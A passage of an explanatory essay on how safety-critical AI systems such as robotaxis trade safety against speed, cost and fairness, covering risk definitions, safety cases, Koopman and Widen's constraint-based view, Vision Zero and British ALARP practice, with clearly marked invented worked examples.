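# Safety as a constraint: how safety-critical AI systems trade safety against other goals

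## Competing goals in safety-critical AI and the vocabulary of assurance

A safety-critical system is one whose failure or misbehaviour can injure or kill people. Aircraft autopilots and nuclear protection systems are long-standing examples. Engineers now also build such systems with artificial intelligence (AI), such as driverless taxis (robotaxis) and software that recommends treatment for patients in intensive care. These systems have to be safe, but people also want them to be useful, available, fair, private, affordable and understandable, and improving one of these qualities often worsens another. Engineers, regulators and ethicists disagree about how much priority safety should have when these goals conflict.

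Suppose a robotaxi is driving at 25 mph along a residential street in California. It comes to a junction with no signs or signals, where a parked van hides the street to the right. There may be a cyclist behind the van.

At 25 mph the car needs about 16 metres to stop, if it takes half a second to react and then brakes hard (at 6 metres per second squared). At 15 mph it needs about 7. Going slowly is therefore safer, and the delay seems small. Over the last 100 feet before the junction, driving at 15 mph instead of 25 adds not quite two seconds, though creeping up at 5 mph adds eleven. Slowing from 25 to 15 mph gently enough to keep the passengers comfortable takes around 20 metres, so the car has to start braking before its sensors can see past the van. If it waits until a cyclist appears, it has to brake hard.

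Drivers also have to consider the traffic behind them. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* tells drivers to move forward slowly when something blocks their view. Its advice on heavy traffic and bad weather also tells them not to block the normal flow of traffic by driving too slowly.

Legality is also a separate matter. Under section 22352 of the California Vehicle Code, the limit is 15 mph at a junction where the driver, during the last 100 feet of the approach, cannot see 100 feet along every joining road. The limit does not apply where stop signs, yield signs or signals control the junction, so the legal speed can differ between two junctions with the same view. German rules instead require an automated vehicle at a junction to stay more than three seconds away from a possible collision, unless its maker justifies the deviation with a systematic safety evaluation.

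*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) points out that the same German regulation rules out any harm to traffic flow and any danger to life and limb, and that no engineer can guarantee both. The paper distinguishes an absolute notion of safety, which tolerates no risk, from a relative notion, which tolerates a sufficiently low risk. Read literally, the passages that use the absolute notion would prohibit automated vehicles altogether.

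Better engineering can reduce the conflict between safety and other goals. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) presents a planner that uses reachability analysis to compute the states a hidden road user could be in, then plans a path that avoids a collision in all of them. The planner also accounts for what the car will or will not see a moment later, so it can prepare one continuation for an empty street and another for a cyclist, rather than drive the whole approach as if a cyclist were certain to be there. In a simulated scenario with a blocked view, it kept its safety guarantee while driving less conservatively. The guarantee depends on assumptions that someone has to choose, such as the top speed of a hidden road user.

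### Risk, harm and loss

The usual starting point for definitions is ISO 26262, the standard in which ISO (2018), the International Organization for Standardization, deals with malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, lay out its chain of terms:

- Harm is physical injury or damage to people.
- A hazard is a potential source of harm that arises from malfunctioning behaviour.
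- Risk is the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm.
- Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that society's moral concepts make unacceptable in the given context.

In the junction example, the car's sensors work as designed but cannot see through a van. ISO (2022) covers this case in a companion standard, ISO 21448, which refers to "hazardous" rather than "malfunctioning" behaviour of the vehicle. The cause of such behaviour may be a technical limit, such as a sensor's range, or a gap in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign that nobody thought to include.

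An example with invented numbers illustrates the definition of risk. Suppose that in 100 of every million crossings a cyclist rides out from behind the van into the car's path. If the car hits one such cyclist in five at 25 mph and one in fifty at 15 mph, slowing down cuts the probability of an injury from 20 to 2 per million crossings. Slowing down also cuts the severity, since a slower car hits less hard.

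The remaining 2 per million are the residual risk. *Residual risk* (2024), an entry in the CCAM Taxonomy, a European glossary of automated mobility, defines this as the risk left once safety measures are in place, based on ISO 26262. An acceptance criterion is the stated test for deciding whether that risk is low enough. Examples in ISO 21448 include a maximum number of incidents per hour, an accident rate per kilometre taken from traffic statistics, and ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Showing that a car meets the criterion is a separate task, and a large one at such low rates. By road testing alone, the developer would need about 1.5 million crossings without an injury to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2 per million.

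ISO 26262 covers only harm to people. UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, uses the broader term "loss", which also includes damage to property and the environment and injury to animals. It also emphasizes the vehicle's overall risk. According to Koopman and Widen, car makers tend instead to assess hazards one at a time and call the vehicle safe if no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk.

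Even "loss" fits some cases badly. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with their work, and the fire department later put the number at 74. The danger in these cases is often obstruction rather than a crash. A robotaxi that stops because it cannot handle a situation safely lowers its own risk of collision, but it may block a fire engine. Partly for this reason, Koopman and Widen would redefine safety as satisfying a set of constraints, of which low enough risk is only one.

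### Objectives, constraints and ways of ranking options

An objective is a quantity that the designer tries to make as large or as small as possible. A constraint is a condition that every acceptable design or action must meet, however well it does on the objectives. For the robotaxi, journey time is an objective and the 15 mph limit is a constraint. The table below lists four ways of covering the last 100 feet. The times for the steady speeds are calculated from distance and speed; the other figures are invented and continue the example above.

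| Approach to the junction | Time over the last 100 feet | Injuries per million crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Creep at 5 mph | 13.6 s | 1 |
| Steady 15 mph | 4.5 s | 2 |
| Steady 25 mph | 2.7 s | 20 |
| Repeated braking and speeding up | 8.0 s | 3 |

An option is Pareto-optimal if no alternative is better on one criterion without being worse on another. The three steady speeds are all Pareto-optimal, but the jerky approach is not, because a steady 15 mph is both quicker and safer. More data could correct the figures, but choosing among the three speeds requires a judgement about how much risk of injury is acceptable to save a second.

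A hard constraint may never be broken. If the 15 mph limit is hard, the robotaxi cannot drive at 25, and its fastest remaining option is 15. A soft constraint may be broken, but doing so adds a penalty to the option's score, and the planner picks the option with the lowest score. If the penalty is a tenth of a second for each mph over the limit, 25 mph still wins, at 3.7 seconds against 4.5. If it is half a second per mph, 25 mph scores 7.7 seconds and loses. Koopman and Widen describe a real case in which a developer programmed a driving automation system to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, and a recall for safety defects followed. In effect, the developer had treated the duty to stop as a soft constraint, while the US road safety regulator treated it as hard. Koopman and Widen add that such a car would probably still look unreasonably risky to the public even if a study showed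 that rolling stops prevented rear-end collisions.

A weighted sum multiplies each criterion by a weight and adds the results into a single score. Let one extra injury per million crossings count for as much as *w* seconds of delay, so that the score to minimise is

*time in seconds + w × injuries per million crossings.*

The robotaxi then does best at 25 mph if *w* is below about 0.1, at 5 mph if *w* is above about 9, and at 15 mph in between. The choice of 15 mph is fairly robust, since *w* can vary about ninetyfold without changing it. For the same reason, an observer who saw the car drive at 15 mph would learn very little about how its designers had weighed seconds against injuries.

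A lexicographic order ranks the criteria, and a lower criterion counts only when options tie on every higher one. With safety at the top, the robotaxi drives at 5 mph and takes nine seconds longer on every crossing to prevent one injury in a million crossings. Journey time would rarely count, because two estimates of risk are rarely equal.

### Safety cases

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the longer process that these ideas are part of in established industries, for systems such as aircraft flight control. Engineers first describe the environment and state what the system is meant to do, and they examine the two together for hazards. They write safety requirements, which constrain what the system may do and how often it may fail, and check that these requirements deal with every hazard they found. They also specify how the system will work, build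 it, and verify that the result meets the requirements.

Bloomfield and Rushby know of no modern aircraft accident caused by a failure in the verification step. They trace the accidents to requirements that did not deal with the hazards. Before the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the likelihood and dangers of a fault in a single sensor.

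The process ends in a safety case (Bloomfield and Rushby prefer "assurance case"), a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the 1957 Windscale fire. Instead of prescribing how to build a plant, the regulator would now set goals, and the operator, who knew the plant better, would have to show how it met them. Other British industries followed after disasters, including offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988 and, most recently, high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

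For an automated vehicle, the "given setting" is the operational design domain, the conditions (such as roads, weather and speeds) in which designers intend it to work. With an ordinary car or aircraft, a human decides whether conditions are too bad to go out. A robotaxi has to make that decision itself, and it also needs an acceptable response when conditions change during a trip, for instance in an unexpected cloudburst.

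Safety cases for large systems run to many pages, and plain prose makes it hard to see which evidence supports which claim. Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, draws the argument as a diagram. Rectangles hold claims, which the notation calls goals. Parallelograms hold strategies, which are ways of breaking a claim into smaller ones. Rounded boxes hold context, and circles hold evidence. Arrows with solid heads connect each claim to its support, and arrows with hollow heads connect it to its context.

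For the robotaxi, the top rectangle might claim that the car is acceptably safe when it crosses junctions without signals. A rounded box beside it would give the operational design domain, say residential streets in dry weather. A parallelogram below the rectangle would state that the argument proceeds hazard by hazard, and one resulting claim would be that the car can always stop short of a road user who emerges from behind an obstacle. Circles at the bottom would refer to a reachability proof, simulation results and track tests. A reviewer can then challenge a specific element. The track tests may have included an adult cyclist but no child on a scooter, or the argument may have left out the hazard of the car braking so sharply that the driver behind runs into it.

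Safety cases are widely used, but it is less clear how much they achieve. Habli and colleagues, who favour them, concede that industries have adopted them because they look sensible, not because anyone has shown conclusively that they work. They also acknowledge that a safety case can become a mere paperwork exercise, as the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan found.

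### What learned components change

The traditional process assumes that engineers can write down what a system should do and then trace that intention into its components. Machine learning breaks this assumption because a training procedure, not a developer, derives a learned component's behaviour from data. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this makes specification and verification, the parts of the process with the best record, the difficult parts for AI.

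*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, explains that a developer may require a component "to identify humans in an image", but nobody can list the correct output for every possible image. If someone could, there would probably be no need for machine learning. The training data therefore becomes the real specification, and it may not match what the designer meant. In Koopman and Widen's example, a system trained on images with too few people in yellow clothing may fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person.

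Learned components are also harder to repair. In conventional software, an engineer can usually find the faulty part and change it. Fixing a learned component requires new data or a changed model. According to Adelard, such a change affects the component's behaviour on all inputs, including those it used to get right, in ways that nobody can currently predict except in the simplest models. Testing is of limited help, since good results on two similar images do not guarantee a good result on a third image that lies between them.

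Learned components also make goals depend on each other, often through a single number. The robotaxi's pedestrian detector outputs a score rather than "person" or "no person", and the car brakes when the score passes a threshold. If the developers lower the threshold, the car detects more pedestrians but also brakes more often for shadows and plastic bags. This makes the ride less comfortable, lengthens the journey, and exposes the driver behind to sudden stops. The threshold also affects fairness. If the detector gives lower scores to some groups of people, perhaps because the training data contained few of them, a high threshold leaves them less protected than others. Adelard notes that developers can deliberately bias such a system towards the safer error, as when a face recognition system at a door errs towards refusing entry. The safer error is fairly obvious at a door but less so on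 a road, where unnecessary braking can also hurt someone.

Training can mix the goals even earlier. Habli and colleagues discuss software for treating sepsis that uses reinforcement learning, meaning it learns to maximise a numerical reward. One risk is that it recommends a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. The developers counter this by adding a penalty to the reward. In the vocabulary above, this penalty is a soft constraint, even if the doctors who asked for it wanted a hard one.

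### Four views of the trade-off

Engineers and regulators who accept all of these definitions can still disagree about what the robotaxi should do at the junction. Four views recur:

- Safety is a set of limits that the car must meet first, and its designers may pursue journey time, comfort and the rest only within those limits.
- Safety has a floor that the car may never go below, and above the floor its designers should keep reducing risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.
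- The car is safe enough when it causes less harm overall than the human drivers it replaces.
- Safety is one value among several, and the people whom the car affects, or their representatives, should weigh it against others such as fairness, privacy and personal autonomy.

The views differ on how strictly safety can take priority when every option carries some risk, and on whether a limit still holds when the component it governs has learned its behaviour from data. They also differ on how much a limit may reduce usefulness, and on what should give way when two limits conflict. Finally, they differ on whether developers can state their priorities precisely enough for a machine to test them, and on whether anyone outside the company can find out what trade-off it actually made.

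## The view that safety is a set of limits to be met first

Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, put limits first in their redefinition of safety. They define a safety constraint as "a limitation imposed on risk or other aspects of the system by stakeholder requirements", and stakeholders include anyone a loss might affect. A system is acceptable if it "meets all safety constraints as shown by a safety case".

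The important word is "all". A car that easily meets nine limits and misses the tenth is unacceptable, however large its margin on the nine. Koopman and Widen's examples of constraints fall roughly into four groups:

- Limits on an individual risk, such as the chance that the car fails to see a pedestrian at dusk.
- Limits on net risk, meaning the total from all hazards together. One version, positive risk balance, requires the car to cause no more harm overall than human drivers do.
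- Limits on patterns of risk, such as crashes that fall mostly on pedestrians or on one neighbourhood.
- Legal and ethical limits that are hard to express as a risk at all, such as obeying stop signs, or never using personal characteristics to choose whom to hit.

An engineer who assesses incidents one at a time will tend to miss patterns, because each incident may be minor. Of the 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 happened around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. (It is also one of the busiest places in the country for emergency calls, which may explain part of the count.)

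Other limits replace an analysis that nobody has the resources to finish. A car maker cannot trace every effect of its fleet on a city's traffic, but it can forbid its cars to enter a street where one of them is already stuck.

### The stop-sign example

In Koopman and Widen's rolling-stop case, the view requires a car to obey a limit even when breaking it would cause fewer injuries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for every ten million stop signs, cars that stop fully are involved in 10 rear-end injuries and injure 1 pedestrian. Cars that roll through whenever the junction looks clear are involved in 6 rear-end injuries and injure 3 pedestrians. Rolling therefore results in 9 injuries rather than 11. Koopman and Widen would still reject it, because the maker has automated a violation of traffic law. If the car then hits a pedestrian it failed to detect, the maker also faces a claim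 for negligent driving.

*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives a fuller legal argument. In US law, a driver who causes harm by breaking a traffic rule without an excuse is generally considered negligent automatically. A court decides guilt on the facts of the particular crash. A good record may reduce the penalty, but having saved a thousand lives does not excuse a homicide. Koopman and Widen want the same standard for computer drivers. In their view, a company that thinks the stop-sign rule does more harm than good should lobby to change it and obey it in the meantime.

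On the invented figures, obeying the law causes two extra injuries per ten million stops, so the limit makes the cars less safe until the law changes. Koopman and Widen accept that some constraints may reduce net safety. Their claim about the public is a prediction. Tesla's recall over rolling stops was real, but the study of rear-end collisions is hypothetical, and nobody knows how people would react to a convincing one. *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) presents as a hypothesis the related idea that people will judge each crash by whether they think they would have avoided it themselves. In an exchange with a reader of his newsletter, Koopman grants that judging incidents one by one may not be optimal on a purely utilitarian basis, but he expects society to insist on it anyway.

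### Why refuse to trade

An older argument for limits, which does not depend on public opinion, is that nothing can make up for a death. Sweden's parliament based road policy on this view in October 1997, when it passed a bill founded on Vision Zero, the aim that eventually nobody will die or be seriously injured in road traffic. Tingvall and Haworth (1999), in *Vision Zero*, give one of the policy's proposed ethical rules: "Life and health can never be exchanged for other benefits within the society". *This is Vision Zero*, a statement by Trafikverket, the Swedish transport administration, adds that roads should not be an exception, since nobody regards deaths as an acceptable result of accidents at work, on the railways or in the air.

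Road planners had usually weighed lives against mobility. Under Vision Zero, mobility becomes a function of safety: the safer the roads and vehicles, the faster people may drive. The planners start from the mechanical force that a human body can withstand without lasting harm, and work back to a speed. Tingvall and Haworth arrive at these long-term maximums, assuming the best vehicle design and that everyone wears a seat belt:

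| Type of road or junction | Possible speed |
|---|---|
| Cars and pedestrians may collide | 30 km/h (19 mph) |
| Cars may hit each other side-on at a junction | 50 km/h (31 mph) |
| Cars may collide head-on | 70 km/h (43 mph) |
| A car can hit only the road's own structures | 100 km/h (62 mph) or more |

Pedestrians may step into the robotaxi's residential street, so the first row applies. It rules out 25 mph and allows 15 and 5 mph, without anyone having to decide how many seconds an injury is worth. The planners can also raise the limit by changing the street, for instance by separating the pedestrian crossing from the traffic. Refusing to trade safety for speed therefore gives a city that wants faster journeys a reason to pay for safer roads.

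Vision Zero is less absolute than its slogan. It largely excludes injuries from which people recover, and Tingvall and Haworth accept that a safe junction may have more accidents than a dangerous one, as long as none of them does lasting damage. They also say zero is not a target for any particular date. They give safety precedence over other issues in road transport, except environmental problems that affect health.

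The argument from irreparable loss is also stronger in some cases than in others. It is a good reason not to trade a cyclist's life for two seconds of a passenger's time, but it does not help much with the stop sign, where there are irreparable losses on both sides.

Another argument is that the people at risk often gain nothing from the trade. The robotaxi's passenger saves the two seconds, while the cyclist behind the van bears the risk. *Vision zero: How it all started*, a history of the Swedish policy, describes the ban on such trades as aimed at professional providers, who make decisions about other people's lives and health.

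In the 2026 essay *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a world in which well-off passengers never die in robotaxis while the risk to pedestrians triples. About 40,000 people a year die on US roads, and 7,522 of those who died in 2022 were pedestrians. If pedestrian deaths tripled to about 22,600 and all other road deaths disappeared, the total would fall by more than 17,000 a year, even though some 15,000 more pedestrians would die.

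In a weighted sum of deaths, enough saved passengers will outweigh any number of dead pedestrians, no matter how many times worse a pedestrian's death counts than a passenger's. Koopman objects that this lets one group's safety concerns override another's. A limit on the risk to pedestrians prevents this, because benefits to passengers do not count towards meeting it.

### Pressure, enforcement and testing

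Even a company that sets sensible weights may not keep to them. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson explains accidents as failures to enforce safety constraints on how people design, build and operate a system. She shows that the more usual explanation, a chain of events that starts with a broken part or a human error, cannot account for some accidents at all.

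Programmers at a chemical plant in England had instructions to make the computer respond to a fault by sounding an alarm and leaving all the controls as they were. One day, a catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and held the flow at its low rate. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Every component, including the software, had worked as specified, but the design lacked a constraint tying the cooling to the state of the reactor.

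Leveson thinks software makes such gaps more likely. Physical materials limit what an engineer can build and how complicated it can get. Software removes many of those limits, so engineers have to impose their own.

Constraints can also weaken after the design is finished. Before the Bhopal disaster of 1984, cost cutting and political pressure led the plant's owners to do without refrigeration, put off maintenance and reduce the workforce. There was no single decision to make the plant dangerous. Leveson draws on the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who described organisations drifting towards the edge of safe behaviour as people look for cheaper and faster ways to work. Each step can look reasonable to the person who takes it. If managers may trade away a little safety for a good enough reason, a company under pressure will keep finding such reasons. A fixed limit still lets people pursue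 any savings that don't cross it.

This is a plausible argument for limits, but the same accidents show that limits fail too. The seals on the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets were meant to keep hot gas from escaping through a joint. Data from earlier flights showed gas getting past the seals and eroding them, and engineers had raised concerns about cold weather, but NASA launched anyway. So Leveson's argument supports limits that come with feedback and with people who have the authority to act on it. Her evidence is accident histories. A comparison between organisations that fix limits and organisations that put a price on risk would be much stronger evidence, but she does not make one.

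Limits are easier to enforce when someone can test them. An inspector can check on a track whether a car comes to a complete stop. Net risk takes far longer to measure. There is about one death per 74 million miles driven on US roads, and when Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies were claiming perhaps one to three million miles each. Two years later the distances were much larger, but Koopman wrote in his 2026 essay that he still knew of no company with enough data for a credible conclusion about deaths. Each software update also makes the earlier miles less useful for predicting later risk.

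Unlike limits on behaviour, limits on outcomes mostly lack this advantage. Showing that robotaxis have not raised the risk for any identifiable group of road users requires separate statistics for each group, which probably take more miles of driving to collect than an estimate of the total risk. A developer who adopts Koopman and Widen's whole list therefore still needs the kind of statistics that make net risk so slow to establish.

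### Who sets the limits

The obvious objection is that someone has to choose which limits to set and at what level, and that choice involves the same trade-off between safety and other goals. An authority that sets a speed limit of 30 km/h instead of 20 has judged that the extra speed is worth the added danger. Vision Zero bases its limits on what the human body can withstand, but this only partly avoids the problem, since people still have to decide which injuries count as serious and how well designed a car to assume.

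A reader of Koopman's essay raised a version of the objection against one of its proposed limits, that robotaxis should not make the transport system as a whole less safe, for example by adding miles to the roads. The reader replied that some of those miles would be trips people could not otherwise make, and that one would have to weigh their value against the added risk. Strictly enforcing a 40 mph limit on interstate highways would also reduce crashes, but the reader doubted that society would or should accept it.

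Koopman does not deny that setting a threshold involves judgement. He writes that a threshold that is merely good enough is fine as long as stakeholders have a say in its level and in how to measure it. Slides by Koopman (2024) list the car and insurance industries, regulators, legislators, road users and consumer advocates as stakeholders. By contrast, the industry white paper *Safety First for Automated Driving* defines acceptable risk partly as risk acceptable to the company developing the car. Koopman and Widen complain that this seems to give developers too much say, although the definition also mentions legal and social criteria.

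This is a good reply to a company that keeps its weights secret, but a weaker one to someone who proposes to publish them for public debate. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Management Core*, work with risk in the traditional sense, and they too leave acceptance criteria to negotiation "on a societal level". They argue that documenting risk explicitly helps the parties communicate. Openness is therefore possible under either approach.

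Limits add something like a veto for each party, and this requires rules. Koopman and Widen name many of the interests involved but give no procedure for deciding whose demands become limits or for settling disagreements about where to set a limit. Much of the disagreement would be about what words mean. Koopman's 2026 list forbids any "substantive" increase in risk to a group and allows "justifiable" departures from the rules of the road, and a company and a pedestrians' association would probably interpret both words differently.

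### Developments since 2024

In a 2025 interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, Koopman said that a company which has met every constraint may then optimise whatever it likes, whether safety or profit. The 2026 essay connects this to satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough on every count instead of searching for the best one. Koopman compares the constraints to air and water: a person in a sealed room needs enough of both, and extra air does not help someone dying of thirst.

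The essay gives eight example constraints. Besides positive risk balance, the protection of identifiable groups, obedience to road rules and the safety of the wider transport system, a robotaxi should:

- avoid crashes about as well as a competent commercial driver;
- have no unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall;
- do nothing that could cost a human driver their licence;
- conform to the industry's own safety and security standards.

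Once a car meets all the stakeholders' constraints, Koopman sees no reason to delay deploying it to improve it further. His approach is stricter than judging by net risk when a car falls short of the thresholds, but more relaxed when the car exceeds them, because the company then has no duty to make a cheap and easy improvement.

Others have adopted part of the idea. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, take the view that constraints are a way to manage risk and extend it from autonomous systems to any complex system. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) proposes a safety argument based mainly on meeting criteria that depend on the stakeholders, both for the vehicle's overall statistics and for particular scenarios. Because those criteria are risk thresholds, the proposal resembles Koopman and Widen's more in form than in content.

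The robotaxi company Waymo has published a similar approach. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria that the company uses to decide whether a new version of its driving system is ready. They cover, among other things, predicted collisions compared with a human benchmark, road rules, cybersecurity, and improper stops that hold up other traffic. Some include minimum passing scores. Waymo considers both overall statistics and good conduct in single events, and the paper describes the choice between them as a false one.

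Waymo's approach differs from Koopman's scheme in two ways. Waymo judges the criteria as a set rather than one by one, so a reader cannot tell whether a strong result on one may make up for a weak result on another. The paper also omits the numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. Waymo (2025) presents the paper as the most detailed account that any such company has given of its safety processes. The paper discloses what Waymo measures but not the levels it requires, and Waymo chooses between safety and other goals when it sets those levels.

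Nolte and colleagues, the most direct critics, doubt that safety needs new definitions. The general risk management standard, ISO 31000, already defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. They argue that engineers could keep the usual formula of probability and severity and widen "harm" to include violations of values such as legality or mobility. They also think Koopman and Widen's broad term "loss" confuses harm with its after-effects. Koopman and Widen had anticipated the suggestion that people should read the old terms more broadly. They argue that companies that care mainly about compliance will choose the interpretation that costs them least, so standards need to define their terms explicitly.

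This disagreement is partly about words, but it affects how the robotaxi should drive. Nolte and colleagues treat physical wellbeing and mobility as values that developers must balance, and they warn that an overly cautious car sacrifices mobility. On their account, creeping up to the junction at 5 mph does some harm, which developers must weigh against the cyclist's injury. Rolling through a stop sign would also be a harm, and a large enough benefit could in principle outweigh it. Koopman and Widen consider it a breach however large the benefit.

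## The view that safety has a floor and is traded above it

Once a robotaxi meets all of Koopman's constraints, its maker can skip a cheap safety improvement. British safety law instead obliges employers and plant operators to keep reducing risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", a duty engineers usually call ALARP. Regulators also set a floor for safety, a level of risk they will hardly ever accept whatever the benefits, and the ALARP duty governs trade-offs above that floor.

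### The three bands

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, developed the scheme for nuclear power. HSE published a first version in 1988, on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, because it thought that people worried about nuclear risks should have an accurate account of them. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended the scheme to hazards in general. It sorts risks into bands, with these guideline figures for a person's chance of dying from the activity in a year:

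| Band | Workers | Members of the public | What the regulator expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The activity changes or stops, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | The operator shows that the risk is ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing further |

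British roads as a whole would fall in the tolerable band. UKROEd's *DfT data highlights role for driver education under new strategy* gives the official count of 1,556 road deaths in Great Britain in 2025, or about 1 for every 43,000 people.

The bands combine rules that regulators had previously tended to use separately. An equity rule sets a maximum risk for everybody, whatever the benefits, but can push regulators into planning for unrealistic worst cases. A utility rule compares the cost of each precaution with the harm it prevents, but puts no limit on the risk that one unlucky person may bear. A technology rule demands state-of-the-art precautions everywhere, which, in HSE's example, would have furniture makers keeping their factories as clean as a drug company's. HSE relies on equity in the top band and mostly on utility below it, with technical standards supporting both. (Some ethicists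 use thresholds in a similar way, to screen out options before weighing the rest.)

The floor is less strict than the table suggests. HSE calls the figures guidelines and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. Even in construction, about 1 worker in 21,000 died in 1999/2000. Public concern can also matter more than the figures. Although domestic gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in the late 1990s, which is below the lowest boundary, HSE took firm enforcement action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks.

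*Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains the legal position. The bands are mostly policy, to help inspectors decide where to spend their time, but the duty to reduce risk to ALARP is law and applies in all three. An operator in the lowest band must therefore still make a cheap improvement, although an inspector probably won't press for it. In the highest band, ONR may let a plant keep running if its operator has no practicable way to cut the risk soon and has a plan to do so later. ONR allows this because some stores of hazardous nuclear material cannot be switched off. A robotaxi company would find it harder to make that argument, because it can park its fleet.

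### Gross disproportion

The test for trading safety above the floor comes from a case about a mining death. Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground road when a large amount of material fell from its side and killed him. According to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, the side had no timber or lining to support it and contained a slippery defect known as a "glassy slant". The Coal Mines Act 1911 gave mine owners an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of these roads secure. An owner could escape liability only by proving that doing so was not reasonably practicable, according to CASCAIDr's summary of the case (2017).

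In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, decided by the Court of Appeal in 1949, Lord Justice Asquith said that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". To be excused, the owner must prove a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice.

This differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a company may refuse any precaution that costs more than it is worth. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* tells inspectors to presume that the company will adopt the precaution unless the company can show why it should not. It would be grossly disproportionate to spend £1 million to save five people from bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. Most real cases lie between these two, and no court has said which factors decide them.

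HSE has some rules of thumb, which go back to its evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry, for how far costs must exceed benefits before a company can refuse a safety measure. The multiple, called a disproportion factor, is about three for workers. For the public, it is about two when the risk is low and ten when it is high.

The rules also limit what an operator may count when weighing a precaution. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* requires operators to subtract their own savings, such as lower repair bills, from the cost of the precaution. ONR does not accept inability to pay as a sufficient argument on its own. It also excludes wider matters, such as the effect on risk at other sites, from the ALARP judgement and considers them later, when it decides what to do about a shortfall. ALARP is thus mainly a rule for trading safety against an operator's money, time and trouble, and it gives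 little guidance to a designer who has to trade safety against privacy.

### A second sensor for a robotaxi fleet

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's position, turns the test into a formula. A company may refuse a precaution if

*cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor.*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company runs 10,000 robotaxis in a city of a million people. Over five years the cars would be involved in 10 deaths. A second sensor, which detects some road users that the first one misses, would prevent 2 of them. Fitting and maintaining it would cost £2,400 per car, or £24 million for the fleet. It would also save the company £4 million on repairs after minor collisions, so the net cost would be £20 million.

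The benefit depends on the official value of preventing a death. Francis (2018), in *£2m fatal accident value is not the cost to society*, cites a figure of £2 million per fatal accident from the Department for Transport. At that value, preventing two deaths is worth £4 million, and the cost is five times the benefit. The department publishes updated values in its *TAG data book*. The current one should be higher, since the government raises the value as incomes grow, but even £2.5 million would only reduce the ratio from 5 to 4 and would change none of these verdicts:

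| Disproportion factor | Most the company has to spend | Per car | Verdict on the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary cost-benefit analysis) | £4 million | £400 | May refuse |
| 2 (low risk to the public) | £8 million | £800 | May refuse |
| 3 (risk to workers) | £12 million | £1,200 | May refuse |
| 10 (high risk to the public) | £40 million | £4,000 | Must fit |

The factor depends on whose risk one calculates. Two deaths a year in a city of a million is an average risk of 2 in a million, near the bottom of the tolerable band. This suggests a factor of about 2, and the company may refuse to fit the sensor. But if half of the people who die come from a group of 20,000 daily cyclists, the cyclists' risk is 1 in 20,000 a year, not far from the unacceptable limit. The factor should then be closer to 10, and the company has to fit the sensor, even though its cost and the number of lives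 at stake are the same.

ONR normally considers the most exposed type of person, which here means the cyclists. ALARP can therefore give some protection to a group that bears an unusually large share of the risk, even without the separate limit for each group that Koopman wants, but only if someone thinks to calculate that group's risk.

The example leaves out injuries, which would strengthen the case for the sensor, and any crashes the sensor might cause by making the car brake unnecessarily. It also applies a test from workplace safety, whereas British law judges automated vehicles against a human benchmark.

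### Medical devices and the EU AI Act

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without making the ratio of benefit to risk worse. Manufacturers must therefore weigh further risk reduction against the benefit to patients instead of the cost to themselves. For example, software for dosing patients in intensive care might require a doctor to confirm every dose, which catches some errors but delays treatment. The manufacturer should stop adding confirmations once the delays do more harm than the extra checks prevent.

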